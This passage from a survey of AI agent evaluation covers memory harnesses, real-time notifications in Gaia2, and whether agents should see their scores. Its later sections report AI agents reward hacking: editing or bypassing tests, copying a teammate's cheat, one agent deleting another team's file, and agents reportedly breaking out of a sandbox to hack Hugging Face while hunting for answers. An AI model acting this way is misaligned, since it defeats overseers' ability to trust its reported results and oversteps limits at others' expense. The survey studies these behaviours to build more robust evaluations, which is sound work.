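Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a competition entry that saves conclusions instead. Its agents test guesses about a game with short runs of actions, then write the confirmed rules, the rejected guesses and any reusable code to files. The files remain available when the context window fills up and a new one starts. Like the note in the switch example, the record of rejected guesses keeps the agent from repeating tests. The system used an open model on a single graphics card, without internet access, and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder does not credit any one component with the result. One of the selected entries also used weights trained by reinforcement learning, and the team changed much else about how the model ran.

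A record can also take the form of a program. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, have the model write each game's rules as code. The harness checks the program's predictions against the history of play, and the agent plans its moves inside the program. If a new grid contradicts a prediction, the model revises the code. With GPT-5.6 Sol, this system scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with the 38.3% that OpenAI obtained by retaining reasoning and adding compaction. The comparison somewhat favours the newer system, because the team reran every game that scored below 80 with a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, but the difference is probably too large for the reruns to explain all of it. The agent seems to benefit from having its theory of the game tested against the record, as well as from remembering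 what happened.

Astra behaved similarly when the Foundation let it run code in a third harness, PRO-LONG. ARC Prize reports that in a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, added others to handle combat and moving patrols, and used another to compare its predictions with what it saw. The Foundation attributes such results to the model and its tools together.

Access to memory doesn't guarantee a good score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists results with custom harnesses on the public games. In a May 2026 test listed there, OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent harness with memory and the ability to run code, scored 5.2%. A June entry that learns skills and creates helper agents from the record of its own play scored 20.5% at about a quarter of the cost. The two entries differ in much besides memory, so the gap between their scores doesn't show how much either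 approach to memory helps.

Some of these claims look stronger than they are because they compare scores from different sets of games. NVIDIA (2026) announced that its agent system, AVO, had raised Claude Opus 5 from a 30% baseline to 100%. The baseline matches the model's official score on the semi-private games, while the 100% is from the easier public ones, so part of the 70-point increase comes from the change of games. Even a perfect public score can mean little, since the Foundation has released a program that gets 100% on every public game by replaying human players' moves.

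## What changes when events happen between the agent's actions?

Most of the environments described so far change only after the agent acts. An agent playing an ARC-AGI-3 game can think for an hour without the grid changing. In STOCKTAKE, the canal can close whatever the agent does, but only after the agent has placed its weekly order. In an email inbox, however, a friend's reply may arrive while the agent is still working out its next step, and the plan it is making may already be out of date.

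If the environment changes only when the agent acts, the next state depends on the current state and the action, as in T(s′ | s, a). If the environment also changes between actions, the next state depends on the time d that the agent took to act as well, so the transition function becomes T(s′ | s, a, d). The agent then needs more than action outcomes, which describe only the effects of its own calls. It can learn of a friend's reply from a notification or by checking the inbox. Timestamps show which of two messages came first and how old the agent's information is. The agent also needs a clock to follow an instruction such as "order a cab if nobody answers within three minutes".

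### A simulated phone with its own schedule

Meta's Agents Research Environments (ARE) is a platform for building environments that keep running while the agent thinks. Its main example is a simulated phone with 12 apps and 101 tools (Andrews, Benhalloum and colleagues, 2025, *ARE*). Each copy of the phone holds roughly 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of contacts, messages and other content, so the agent has to look things up.

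ARE treats everything that happens as an event, including tool calls, messages from the user and changes made by other people. A designer can schedule an event for a fixed time or make it follow another event, such as a friend's reply one minute after the agent's message. The platform logs every event with its time. A *notification policy* lists the types of events that the agent is notified about. The harness inserts these notifications into the agent's input before each call to the model. The agent has to use its tools to find out about any other events.

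In one example, a user wants the family's streaming password, and the agent has already asked the user's mother for it in a chat app. The user now asks the agent to forward the password to the user's father as soon as it arrives. While the agent is searching the chats, the mother emails the password. The setting determines what the agent learns at that moment.

| Setting | Events that trigger a notification | When the mother's email arrives |
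|---|---|---|
| Low | Messages from the user only | The agent receives nothing and finds the email only if it checks the inbox |
| Medium (Gaia2's default) | Also emails, chat messages, calendar changes by other people, order updates, and cancelled or finished cab rides | The agent gets a notification before its next step |
| High | Also new products, discount codes, new flats to rent and changes in a cab's status | The agent gets the same notification, possibly among others about new products |

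The policy selects events by type, regardless of relevance. Under the medium setting, a junk email triggers a notification just as the mother's email does. But in one sample task, the agent must buy red size 6 running shoes once the shop stocks a pair for under $100. New stock triggers a notification only under the high setting, so under the default setting the agent has to keep checking the shop.

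The system prompt includes the policy, which helps the agent interpret a lack of notifications. Earlier, how much an agent could infer from an empty event log depended on c, the share of relevant events that the log records. Here the agent can know that c is 1 for emails and 0 for new shoes. If it hasn't been notified of an email, none has arrived, but the lack of a notification about shoes is no evidence either way.

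### Charging for thinking time

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 800 scenarios built on the simulated phone, with 160 in each of five categories. Execution tasks require a series of changes, Search tasks require finding an answer, and Ambiguity tasks contain a contradiction or gap that the agent should report. In Adaptability tasks, something happens as a result of the agent's earlier actions, such as a friend proposing a different time for a meeting. Time tasks last up to five minutes and require the agent to act at the right moment.

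The platform pauses its clock while it waits for the model's response, then moves the clock forward by the time the model took to generate it. Any events scheduled for that interval then take place. The platform doesn't count delays caused by server failures.

One Time task asks the agent to message some colleagues and order a cab if they have not replied after three minutes. The grader accepts the order from 5 seconds before the correct time to 25 seconds after it, so between 175 and 205 seconds after the messages. Suppose an agent takes d seconds to produce each action. After sending the last message, it spends d seconds deciding to wait, waits w seconds, and spends another d seconds producing the order, which therefore goes out at

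w + 2d.

If w is 180, an agent with d = 10 orders after 200 seconds and passes. An agent with d = 40 makes the same decisions but orders after 260 seconds and fails. It would pass only if it waited 95 to 125 seconds, so it would need to know how slow it is.

Thinking time also delays the response to unexpected events. Gaia2 allows about 27 seconds for an action that should follow an event immediately. If the event occurs while the model is generating a response, the agent doesn't see the notification until that response is finished. If each response takes d seconds and the agent needs one more to react, it acts between d and 2d seconds after the event. It is always in time when d is 10, sometimes late when d is 20, and always late when d is 30.

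The first published results show this cost clearly. The table gives the percentage of scenarios passed, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Execution | Search | Time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 31.9 | 26.2 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 52.7 | 64.2 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 69.2 | 79.6 | 0.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9 | 59.8 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | 57.7 | 7.3 |

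More reasoning made GPT-5 much better at Execution and Search but lowered its Time score to zero. Froger and colleagues repeated the Time tasks in an "instant" mode, in which every action takes one simulated second however long the model reasons. GPT-5's score with high reasoning rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. Evidently, GPT-5 had failed about a third of the tasks only because it acted too late.

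The models still failed most Time tasks in instant mode, so slowness isn't the only difficulty. Some tasks require several actions at almost the same moment, and the harness allowed only one tool call per step. But when Froger and colleagues let three models make parallel calls, with thinking time counted as usual, no Time score changed by more than 1.5 points.

The harness may have slowed the reasoning models unnecessarily. It discarded their private reasoning after every step, as the original ARC-AGI-3 harness did, and Froger and colleagues acknowledge that this may not suit GPT-5 or Claude. On ARC-AGI-3, thinking was much shorter when the reasoning was retained. Retaining it might also have saved GPT-5 some time on Gaia2, but nobody has published that comparison.

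Speed also depends on the computers that run the model, so the same model could score higher with a faster provider. This is a reason to report both modes. The default mode is closer to what a user would experience, because someone waiting for a cab cares about the delay whatever its cause. Instant mode is better for finding out whether a model can plan around time at all.

### Scores from 2026

Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* is of little use for judging current models because its newest entry dates from 30 September 2025. GPT-5 with high reasoning is still first, with 42.1%.

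*SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) ran all 800 scenarios with newer models in three harnesses. The highest score was 62.8%, from Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. That is about 15 points above GPT-5's average of 48.2% on the five main categories. Meta's overall figure of 42.1% is not directly comparable because it also averages in two harder conditions, described below.

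The best Time score rose from 8.5% in 2025, for Claude 4 Sonnet with extended thinking, to 34.4%, which matches GPT-5's score when its thinking time wasn't counted. The best Adaptability score was 37.5%, compared with 42.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet with thinking a year earlier. The harnesses differ, so this doesn't mean that models have become worse at adapting, but there is no sign of progress either. Jung and colleagues note that their scores also reflect the speed of each harness and model service.

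A smaller test of faster models gives similar results. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a simple agent passed 25.0% of Time tasks with Gemini 3 Flash and 28.1% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These scores fit a sample of 32 scenarios per category, so the two results differ by one task. Neither team tested the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Random events and broken tools

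Gaia2's Noise condition reuses 160 of the scenarios but adds irrelevant events, such as incoming emails and new products, at a default rate of ten a minute. Tools also fail at random with a probability of 0.1, and some have altered descriptions or arguments.

Froger and colleagues varied the amount of noise for Claude 4 Sonnet. It passed 31.2% of scenarios with no noise, 35.0% with low noise, 23.8% at the default level and 8.1% with high noise. The small rise at low noise is probably chance, but the later drop is large. Tool failures and irrelevant events increased together, so the results don't show how much of the drop the events caused. An experiment that added only the events would measure their effect.

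Varying the notification setting would also be useful. Neither of Meta's papers compares the low, medium and high settings on the same scenarios, and no other published test appears to. Andrews and colleagues suggest that agents may behave differently depending on how many notifications they get, but this remains a hypothesis. The Noise scenarios would suit such a test, because the high setting would add new products to the agent's input, while under the medium setting the agent would see them only if it looked in the shop.

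### Apps that answer through other agents

In the Agent2Agent condition, the main agent loses direct access to the apps. Each app has its own agent, which carries out requests and sends back a report. To find out where most of a user's friends live, for example, the main agent has to ask the contacts and chat agents. It sees their reports instead of the tool results, so it can miss a fact that an app's agent read but left out of its report.

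GPT-5 with high reasoning passed 17.9% of these scenarios, about half its score in the Noise condition, while Claude 4 Sonnet passed 27.9%. By default, the same model runs the main agent and the app agents, but Froger and colleagues also tried mixing Claude 4 Sonnet with the weaker Llama 4 Maverick. Teams using only Llama passed 8.5%, and teams using only Claude passed 29.3%. The two mixed teams passed 16.2% and 18.3%, though the paper's table and text are inconsistent about which team got which score. Success therefore depended on both the main agent that gives instructions and the app agents that report back.

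### Should the harness push events, or should the agent check?

An agent that *polls* checks for changes at intervals. If it checks the inbox every 30 seconds, an email waits 15 seconds on average before the agent sees it, and the agent then needs time to react. More frequent checks shorten the delay but require more model calls and add more text to the history. Gaia2's grader ignores actions that only read information, so polling doesn't directly lower the score, but it uses simulated time and counts towards a limit of 200 steps. Polling can also miss short-lived events. If the running shoes come into stock and sell out within 20 seconds, an agent that checks every 30 seconds may never see that they were available.

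When the harness pushes events, the agent can stop working until something happens. ARE's `wait_for_next_notification` tool replaces repeated checks with one call, but it works only for events on the policy's list. Under the low setting, an agent that used it to wait for the mother's email would not wake when the email arrived.

Each notification adds text and may distract the agent from its task, so sending more of them isn't always better. Gaia2's Time and Adaptability scenarios deliberately include events that resemble the important ones. For example, if a user asks the agent to change a plan when one friend replies, a message from another friend could prompt the wrong change.

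The closest experimental comparison concerns messages between agents. Feng and colleagues tested systems in which a main agent, the orchestrator, assigns parts of a task to other agents and supervises them. In one version, the orchestrator reviewed the plan every 5, 10 or 20 steps. In another, the working agents contacted it when they needed help. The researchers randomly removed tools during the work to see how quickly each system recovered.

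More frequent polling increased recoveries and shortened delays, but cost more. When the working agents asked for help themselves, the system recovered in 92% of cases, with an average delay of 1.67 steps. With a check every 20 steps, a problem that arose at a random moment would go unnoticed for about ten steps on average. On Gaia2, more frequent polling improved Adaptability but could lower overall success because it interrupted the work.

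This is good evidence that a timely message can be better than a fixed schedule of checks, but it does not show which notification setting is best. A working agent knows what has gone wrong and can choose when to report it, whereas ARE's policy forwards every event of a given type.

Deployed assistants use a mixture of these methods. Jung and colleagues describe how Claude Code and Hermes, another agent harness, can run jobs at scheduled times, which lets an agent check for news without a prompt from the user. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) presents a phone assistant triggered by the phone's notifications. Its harness collects notifications in short windows, removes those of low value, and passes on the rest with their source, time, urgency and possible actions. This reduces distraction, but it adds a short delay, and the filter may remove something important.

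In Gaia2, the user always gives the agent a task first, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an assistant can offer help without being asked. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) extends ARE to test this, with simulated users who operate the apps themselves. An assistant that hasn't been given a task has to decide whether a cancelled flight matters to the user at all, while a Gaia2 agent can judge each notification against its instructions.

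### Do agents notice how much time has passed?

Even when nothing arrives, an agent's information gets older. Suppose 10% of the prices in a shop change every hour, each with equal probability. If the agent has just read a price, the probability that it is unchanged after t hours is

0.9ᵗ.

After one minute this is about 99.8%, and after six hours it is about 53%. The calculation is the prediction step of the belief update, repeated for each hour that has passed. An agent can't do this calculation without knowing how much time has passed, and the conversation looks the same whether the user replied after a minute or the next morning.

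Language models often get this judgement wrong. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) uses the term *temporal blindness* for their tendency to treat the world as unchanged between messages. The researchers asked people whether, after various amounts of time, an agent should call a tool again or answer from the information it already had, and compared these preferences with the models' choices. Even with timestamps, no model scored above 65% on their normalised measure of agreement. The models sometimes relied on old information and sometimes repeated calls unnecessarily.

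Instructions in the prompt helped most models only a little, while further training on this kind of decision could help more. People's preferences are an imperfect standard, since people may misjudge how fast something changes, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Still, the result suggests that a model may not use a timestamp it is given. *ChronoState* (2026) explores feeding the elapsed time into the model as a separate number instead of writing it in the prompt.

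When simulated time runs faster than real time, an evaluation must also keep its clocks consistent. ARE speeds up the simulation when an agent calls a waiting tool, so a task lasting hours can finish in minutes. Jung and colleagues' system runs in real time while the agent is busy and jumps ahead when nothing is happening, so a benchmark covering 40 calendar days took a median of 5.9 hours to run. If the agent's own computer still showed the real date, a new email could appear to come from weeks in the future, so their system also supplies the simulated time to the agent's programs and memory.

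To check that skipping idle time did not change the results, an agent using Claude Haiku 4.5 was run on 50 Gaia2 scenarios, seven times each, with and without skipping and on the original platform. Every scheduled event arrived within two seconds of its planned time, and the success rates overlapped.

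## Should an agent see its reward or score while it works?

A score shows the agent whether an event matters, while a notification only reports the event and leaves the agent to judge. The agent in ThinkingBox never sees a score, while the agent in Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's grid game sees a running total and a log of gains and losses. Some evaluations even let the agent read the code that computes the score. The table compares four designs with the kinds of work they resemble.

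| What the agent sees | What it can learn | Similar work |
|---|---|---|
| No score (as in ThinkingBox and ARC-AGI-3) | Only what the environment's replies reveal | Answering customers who never write back |
| A score at the end | Whether the whole attempt worked, in time for the next attempt only | Submitting a bid or a grant application |
| A running score | Whether things have just got better or worse | Running an advertising campaign while watching sales |
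| The scoring code or tests | What counts as success, before it acts | Repairing software that has a test suite |

A running score can reveal hidden state, such as the reversal in the customer record example. Scoring code reveals the goal R but, on its own, not the current state. A coding agent that can run the tests at any time gets both kinds of information, since each run also shows how its current code performs.

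### Two mistakes with the same total

Suppose an agent processes two orders for a shop. It earns 10 points for each finished order and loses 5 for each mistake. In one run it sends a parcel to a customer's old address. In another it uses the right addresses but refunds one customer twice. Both runs end with

2 × 10 − 5 = 15.

If the agent considered the two mistakes equally likely beforehand, seeing the total doesn't change that, because either mistake would produce it. A log entry such as "order 2 sent to a previous address" identifies the mistake. A running score would also help if the penalty were applied immediately, because a drop just after the refund would point to the refund. The designer could also make one penalty 5 and the other 7, but the agent would need to know which penalty goes with which mistake.

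A pass-or-fail verdict contains even less information because it has only two possible values. With k attempts, an agent can distinguish at most 2ᵏ explanations, so separating 1,000 takes at least ten. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that language models usually train on this single bit per attempt, and they propose training on written critiques as well. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) identifies settings where learning from written feedback is strictly easier than learning from rewards.

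Labels have a mixed record, however. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that writes a reward function, a short program that awards points. A separate program then learns to play a game using those points. In one game, DoorKey-8×8, the player must find a key, open a door and reach a goal. After a trial run, the language model receives feedback and can revise its reward function, up to three times. The table shows how often the trained players succeeded with different kinds of feedback.

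| Feedback to the language model | DoorKey-8×8 (%) | KeyCorridor (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Success rate and average reward | 68.6 | 11.5 |
| The same numbers and a general list of common mistakes | 87.6 | 70.7 |
| Numbers, list and a label for any mistake detected | 97.6 | 86.7 |

Numbers alone did much worse than the full feedback. But on KeyCorridor, most of the improvement came with the general list, which is the same in every run and so has no information about the current one. The labels added 10 and 16 points, and both differences could be due to chance. Labels can also be wrong. In a smaller test with three repeats, success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100% after the removal of a mistake detector that had apparently been flagging mistakes that hadn't happened.

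In another experiment, Wang and colleagues removed the text descriptions of game events, which had been available to both the language model and its reward function. Success on DoorKey-8×8 changed little, from 96.6% to 94.4%. The reward function could still check what the player was carrying, so the event text mostly repeated information it already had. On KeyCorridor, success rose from 55.2% to 86.8% without the text. Wang and colleagues suggest that the descriptions had led the model to write overly specific rules. But the rise may be due to chance, because there were only five repeats and their results varied widely.

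### Learning from rewards in the context window

A score is useful during an evaluation only if the agent can learn from it without changing the model's weights. The standard test of this ability is the *multi-armed bandit*, in which the agent repeatedly chooses one of several buttons. Each button gives a reward of 1 with a fixed, unknown probability and otherwise gives 0. The agent has to balance pressing the button that has worked best so far against trying the others to learn more about them.

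*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) mainly used five buttons, one of which paid 60% of the time and the others 40%. A program that tries each button once, then always presses the one with the highest average payout, does badly. The best button has a 0.4 probability of paying nothing on its first press. The probability that at least one of the other four pays on its first press is 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 0.87. When both happen, the program never returns to the best button, because that button's average stays at 0 while another's stays above 0. This alone makes the program fail in about 35% of runs (0.4 × 0.87).

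GPT-4 made the same kind of mistake. With a basic prompt that listed every press and payment, it permanently abandoned the best button in more than 60% of runs. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried many other prompts, and also tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The only combination that worked well was GPT-4 with a prompt that hinted it should explore, told it to reason before answering, and summarized the number of presses and average payment for each button. It then earned about as much as a standard bandit algorithm. The same prompt failed without the summary.

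For this game, the counts and averages are a sufficient statistic, so GPT-4 could have worked out everything in the summary from the list. It had failed to process the rewards properly, and a better-organised history fixed that. Park and colleagues' list of visited cells later had a similar effect in a different task.

Newer models can improve their answers using a plain history of rewards, at least on some tasks. In Song, Moeini and colleagues' *Reward Is Enough* (2025), a model attempts the same task over many rounds. Each prompt contains the model's earlier answers, each followed by the word "Reward" and a number, with no explanation of what was wrong. In one test, GPT-4.1 played the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Its answers improved as the history grew, and the method did better than two others in which the model criticises its own work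 in words. The gains were smaller when the team left out the rewards or shortened the history.

More rounds also give a model more chances to succeed, and in some rounds the prompt asked for an answer unlike any before. The comparison without rewards shows that the rewards helped too. But in the Game of 24, the model produced the rewards itself by rating its own answers. It received no outside information, so the gain must have come from the model being better at checking answers than at producing them. An agent that cannot see whether a customer's record has changed could not make up for that by rating itself.

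Words in the prompt can also lead a model away from the choices its rewards support. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) found that models' choices in bandit experiments depended partly on what the options' names suggested. The names of actions and events in an evaluation can therefore influence an agent, even if the designer intended them only as identifiers.

### When the agent can see how its work will be scored

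*Reward hacking* is getting a high score by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task. An agent might alter the tests or write a program that works only on those tests. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluation group METR reports that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common, or roughly 30%, on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks in which the model could read the whole scoring function.

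METR suggests that seeing the scoring function made it easier to get around and may have given the model the idea of cheating. It also notes that the RE-Bench tasks may have been harder and that the two sets used different harnesses. METR's staff searched for cheating differently too. On RE-Bench, they read every run in the task families where suspiciously high scores had exposed cheating, while on HCAST a second model picked out runs for them to review. The gap is large enough that seeing the function probably explains part of it, but we can't tell how much from this comparison.

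Seeing the scoring does not make everyone cheat. METR knows of only one person who cheated on its tasks in a comparable way, even though the human testers could earn money with higher scores. The model received no reward for its score in these evaluations, but METR thinks it learned to cheat during training, when high scores were rewarded. If so, the model would still tend to cheat when the scoring is hidden, though it would have one less opportunity to do so.

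*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) varied the agent's access to the tests. It changed tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written task description. For instance, if the description implies that a function should return 2, the altered test requires 3. Agents had instructions to follow the description and to stop if they found a faulty test, so passing nearly always meant cheating. On 349 tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% with one expected value altered and 54% with a contradictory test added.

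The team compared three levels of access to the tests. When agents could read and edit the tests, cheating was common. When the tests were hidden, cheating fell almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original, possible tasks. With read-only tests, performance on the original tasks recovered and agents could no longer cheat by editing the tests, though other ways of cheating still worked. The near-zero rate with hidden tests is weak evidence of honesty, because an agent that cannot see that the test requires 3 has almost no way of passing it, even if it is willing to cheat.

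Feedback on failed attempts had a smaller effect. When agents could submit several times and learn which tests had failed, they passed 83% of the original tasks instead of 80%, and their cheating rate on the contradictory tasks rose from 33% to 38%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a model becomes more likely to cheat after honest attempts fail.

Some models cheated much less when they had an accepted way to stop. With an option to ask for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. The "cannot be determined" option in Dip and colleagues' experiments similarly reduced wrong answers.

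Instructions alone are less reliable. A strict prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on short programming problems, but on the larger software tasks GPT-5 still cheated 54% of the time with a strict prompt, compared with 66% with a loose one. METR found that telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. In *Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results*, a small repeat of METR's experiment, o3 cheated in all ten runs. Clearer instructions did not help, but adding an instruction about the situation lowered the count to three. The tasks in *BAITBENCH* (2026) contain optional shortcuts in machine-learning data, such as near-copies of the test examples. A prompt about valid methods lowered the cheating rate by about 6 percentage points, from above 50%.

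### Differences between current models

The models in ImpossibleBench are now old, and newer ones differ greatly in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes three kinds of behaviour that count as cheating: interfering with the scoring, meeting a goal by means that defeat its purpose, and overstepping limits on what the agent may do. In one case, an agent told to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

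| Model | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

The figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a news report on the tracker, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The rates show that the risk of revealing the scoring depends heavily on the model. Leaving a benchmark's tests open could be nearly harmless with GPT-6.2 Astra but badly distort the results for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rates do not show what a visible score adds, because they do not compare the same scenarios with and without one. The deleted file is also not a case of exploiting a score in the narrow sense.

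### A teammate's accepted cheat

An agent can learn how the grader behaves without seeing its own score or the scoring code. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six models and about 20,000 agents. The agents shared a record of their teammates' submissions. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026), the programming exercises contained a defective test. Agents were told not to bypass the test and could report it instead.

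Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% when the record contained only legitimate work. An accepted submission is feedback about the goal, since it shows that the grader will reward this kind of answer regardless of the instructions. When agents then faced a new problem with an empty record, 70% cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record.

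Feedback from the grader can't be the whole explanation, though. Vaid also changed only the label on the cheat. Nearly every agent copied the cheat when it was labeled "accepted", but most also copied it when it was labeled "rejected". An agent that was only learning what the grader rewards should have avoided a rejected answer. Perhaps the example itself matters because it shows that a shortcut exists and saves the agent the work of finding one.

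Merely describing the scoring rule also had an effect. When Vaid told agents that their work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work.

Again, models differed. According to Newsroom America, Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and recognised every time that the test was faulty. In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) planted an approved cheat in a code repository and ran Anthropic's Claude Code there 200 times. Claude Code never copied or removed the cheat. Mawer concludes that cheating spreads through the rules for accepting work and not through the code, but the test covered only one company's tool, so the choice of model could explain the result equally well.

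*DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of 100 Gemini agents doing mathematical research at Google DeepMind found a weakness in the grader, and that the exploit spread to other agents within 27 minutes. 14% of the agents cheated despite instructions not to, and about a quarter reported the problem.

### Should evaluations hide the score?

Hiding the scoring makes it harder for an agent to inflate its success rate by cheating. Suppose one agent honestly solves 72 of 100 tasks, while another solves 60 and cheats on 12 more. If the grader runs only tests that the agents can see and satisfy by cheating, both score 72%. A running score can also give an agent information it wouldn't have in real use. When an agent books a real hotel, no score drops if it forgets to save a request, so an agent that relied on that signal would look more dependable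 in the test than at work.

The argument for hiding the tests is weaker for coding. Zhong and colleagues let their agents see the tests, partly because programmers can usually see a project's unit tests. Without them, the agents completed fewer of the solvable tasks, probably because tests often settle details that a description leaves vague. Hiding the tests may therefore lead evaluators to underestimate how well an agent would do at work. It also hides any tendency to cheat, which a company would want to know about before deploying the agent.

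Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, of which a language model classified 217 as reward hacking and 45 as test tampering. Nobody has verified these complaints, and they can't show how often the problems occur because the number of uses without problems is unknown. Still, they suggest that agents also cheat on tests outside evaluations.

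An agent may also look for a score or an answer that is hidden from it. In July 2026, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

A programmer sees a project's tests but not every situation in which people will later use the software. A coding evaluation can reproduce this by giving the agent read-only tests but scoring it on other tests that it never sees. A program written only to satisfy the visible tests should then fail. But the hidden tests need to be good, and they may add little to other checks. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports that a language-model judge was highly effective at spotting clear cases of cheating and that hidden tests improved detection only slightly. Zhong and colleagues' judges caught 86 to 89% of cheating on short problems but only 42 to 65% on large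 software projects, where hidden tests might be more useful.

If the evaluation had both visible and hidden tests, the second agent in the example would pass the visible tests on 72 tasks and the hidden tests on about 60. Some honest solutions also fail hidden tests, so the gap of about 12 tasks is only a reason to read those runs. An evaluation with a single set of tests would not have shown this gap.

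## How can an evaluation's interface be matched to real deployment?

Designers can match an evaluation's other channels to deployment in the same way as a coding agent's tests, by finding out what the deployed agent receives and giving the tested agent the same. For example, a hypothetical company might plan to use an agent to handle IT support tickets. Employees write that they are locked out or need some software, and the agent looks up their accounts, makes changes and closes the ticket.

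### Comparing the channels

The company starts by listing every channel through which the agent will receive information in deployment. For each channel, it notes what the agent may read, how long information takes to arrive, how often it is missing or wrong, how much of it the harness keeps, and whether it includes a score. It then compares the list with its draft evaluation.

| Channel | At work | In the draft evaluation |
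|---|---|---|
| Employee's messages | Arrive after minutes or days, often without the device's name | A language model replies at once with every detail |
| Staff directory | Read-only, up to an hour out of date | Always current |
| Password-reset tool | Takes effect within 10 minutes; fails silently in 3% of tickets | Takes effect at once and never fails |
| Audit log | Administrators only | Open to the agent |
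| Notifications | Reopened tickets | None |
| Earlier messages and tool replies | Summarised after 100,000 tokens | Kept in full |
| Satisfaction rating | Goes to managers the next day | The agent sees a pass or fail after each ticket |

Most of these differences make the draft too easy. Because no tickets are reopened, the draft also never tests whether the agent returns to a problem it had treated as solved. The company should take the delays and failure rates from the logs of its real systems, not from their documentation.

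Copying a low error rate exactly isn't always practical. If 3% of tickets involve a silent failure, a test with 200 tickets contains about six of them, too few to measure how the agent copes. The company can run ordinary and faulty tickets separately and weight the results. If the agent resolves 62% of the ordinary tickets and 20% of the faulty ones, its expected success rate at work is

0.97 × 62 + 0.03 × 20 = 60.7%.

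The company should report both parts, since the average hides how badly the agent handles silent failures.

Once the channels match, the company changes one at a time and measures how much the result changes. If the success rate rises from 61% to 72% when the agent can read the audit log, but only to 62% when the harness keeps the full history, then access to the log matters much more than the extra memory. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point rise from 61%, the company needs about 350 independent runs of each version. The effect of one channel can also depend on another, as it did with the board and the commands in the xiangqi experiment. An agent that can read an account back after changing it may gain little from the audit log, so the company should test those two channels in all four combinations.

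### A partly matched test at a bank

*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank, screens its customer support agents in simulation before customers use them. The tested agent has the same tool descriptions as the deployed one. Read-only tools, such as a search of the help pages, can stay live, but any tool that would change a record returns an invented reply. The simulation therefore doesn't test delays, side effects or the behaviour of the bank's own systems.

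The team compared simulated and real conversations for four versions of an agent that helps with card deliveries. The simulated scores ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.74, which could easily be chance with only four versions. Simulated customers also wrote far more than real ones, who wrote 50 words or fewer in total in 89.0% of conversations, compared with 22.4% for simulated customers.

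Even so, the simulation helped the team compare 29 configurations of a later agent and choose the open model Qwen3.5-122B to replace GPT-5.2. In simulation, Qwen had failed a check on retrieving information in 35.2% of conversations, compared with 2.4% for GPT-5.2, so the team revised Qwen's prompt. In a live test, the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a person then rose by 8.8 percentage points, with no clear change in satisfaction. Alcobaça and colleagues report no live tests of the configurations they rejected based on the simulation, so they may have discarded some good ones.

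### Renaming the tools

Changing an interface's wording can help show whether an agent has learned a task or only the interface it trained on. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, February 2026) tested agents that had trained on recordings of stronger models at work. Its method, *interface perturbation*, renamed the actions in 16 environments without changing the tasks. One version used synonyms, such as "press" for "click", and another used meaningless symbols. Both kept a written description of what each action does, so an agent that read the descriptions could still do the task.

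The table shows some of the scores. WebShop is a simulated shopping site, and the study used two versions of it, from the benchmark collections AgentBench and AgentGym.

| Agent | Environment | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
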